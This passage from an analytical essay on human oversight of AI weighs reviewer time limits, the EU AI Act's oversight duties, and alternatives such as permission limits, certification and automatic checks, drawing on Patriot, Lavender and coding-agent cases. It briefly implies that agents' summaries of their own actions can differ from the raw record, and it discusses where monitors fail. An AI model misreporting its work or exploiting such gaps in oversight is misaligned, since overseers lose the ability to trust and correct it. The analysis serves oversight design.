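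A time limit is easy to write into a contract and to test, unlike "appropriate" judgement. The group argues that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in under about three seconds, and that extra time keeps helping until about seven. But one of the two studies it cites measured how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the road, which may be a poor guide to how long operators need to identify an aircraft on a radar screen. The group also says an operator cannot process and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, so by that reasoning five seconds would often be too short.

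The group accepts that time is not enough without training, good displays and commanders who expect scrutiny. Lavender supports that caution, because the officers approving its targets reportedly took about four times the proposed minimum time and still checked very little. Much of the group's evidence comes from accidents with Patriot, a defensive system that the exemption might cover. The rule would help most with offensive weapons that leave no time for a decision, where it would at least make a refusal physically possible.

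### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

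An organisation could comply with the Act without showing that its overseers catch errors, because the Act doesn't set a detection rate they must reach. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, as the Patriot soldiers' untested confidence suggests. A regulator who wanted to know whether overseers catch errors could ask for the results of tests with planted errors, including the margin of uncertainty and how often overseers refused needlessly.

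The Act also exempts AI used solely for military purposes, and an agent that writes ordinary software generally isn't high-risk under it. The duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

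A wider agreement may follow. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. A promise of human control could mean as little as "positive human control" did for Patriot, but the independent checks could make it meaningful if inspectors tested the overseers as well as the AI.

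### The case for dropping human review

If reviewers catch few errors, their approval may do harm by making everyone else feel safe. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. An organisation whose reviewers have this problem can use their time for something more useful.

The simplest alternative is to limit what the system can do. An agent without permission to delete the customer database can't delete it, no matter how tired its user is. Schiff's bill would similarly bar uncrewed weapons from choosing new targets after they lose contact with their operators. Such limits make a system less useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that must wait for orders is of little use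 once an enemy jams the signal.

Limits also fail when somebody lifts them without realising the consequences, as the tactical director did with Patriot's launchers in 2003. Many Claude Code users switch off permission checks, so a company that relies on limits should not let individual users remove them.

Another option is to certify the system before anyone uses it. M. L. Cummings, the former fighter pilot who wrote the Technology and Society essay, supports this with two accidents in which people were in control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had supplied the wrong coordinates. The F-15 pilots had to identify a moving target under pressure, a task people often get wrong. The bomber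 crew had little chance of catching an error made long before take-off.

Cummings therefore wants a senior decision-maker to certify in advance that the target is legitimate and to specify under what conditions. Engineers would also have to certify the weapon beforehand by proving that it identifies targets significantly better than people do. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. But Tomahawks also hit the school in Minab. Even a certified weapon depends on the competence of whoever chooses the target, and that competence is most useful before the launch.

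Cummings conceded in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test for every error in weapons that rely on machine learning to recognise moving targets. Conditions can also change after a test. Developers trained Maven's image recognition largely on data collected in Afghanistan, and according to Americans for Responsible Innovation it was of little use in Ukraine until they added images from there. AI agents have both problems, so certification is more realistic for a narrow job, such as sorting invoices, that a company can retest automatically with each new version.

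Automatic checks are the third alternative, and they work best where someone can define an error precisely. Repetition doesn't make them less reliable. In Anthropic's test, the human testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed, where their refusals would have mattered most.

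That result is a good reason to drop routine approval of single commands, but a weaker reason to remove people altogether, because the testers had little at stake and may have lacked expertise. Somebody also has to notice when an automatic check stops working. A few specialists can do that by planting errors for the check to find and comparing the agent's own summaries with the raw record of what it did. This work takes skill and gives people more practice than clicking "approve".

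### Which route suits which work

Human review is the better choice when a person has relevant information the machine lacks, has time to use it, and catches a good share of planted errors. Examples include deciding whether a plan fits what a client wants and, provided the officer can see who is there, whether a lawful strike is worth the harm it will do. Measures for keeping overseers competent are worthwhile in these cases.

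Limiting what an agent can do is better for actions that nobody can undo and that the task does not require. Few jobs require an agent to erase backups, so removing that power would hardly affect its usefulness. Certification suits narrow tasks in stable conditions, especially when the machine has to act faster than a person can think. For large volumes of work with clearly defined errors, an organisation should use automatic checks and have people examine a sample.

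Software that proposes targets in a crowded city, for example, fits none of these descriptions. It makes errors that no program can define in advance, conditions change daily, and nobody can reverse a bombing. If its users also want approvals faster than officers can examine the evidence, the remaining choices are to give the officers enough time or not to use the software for choosing targets there.
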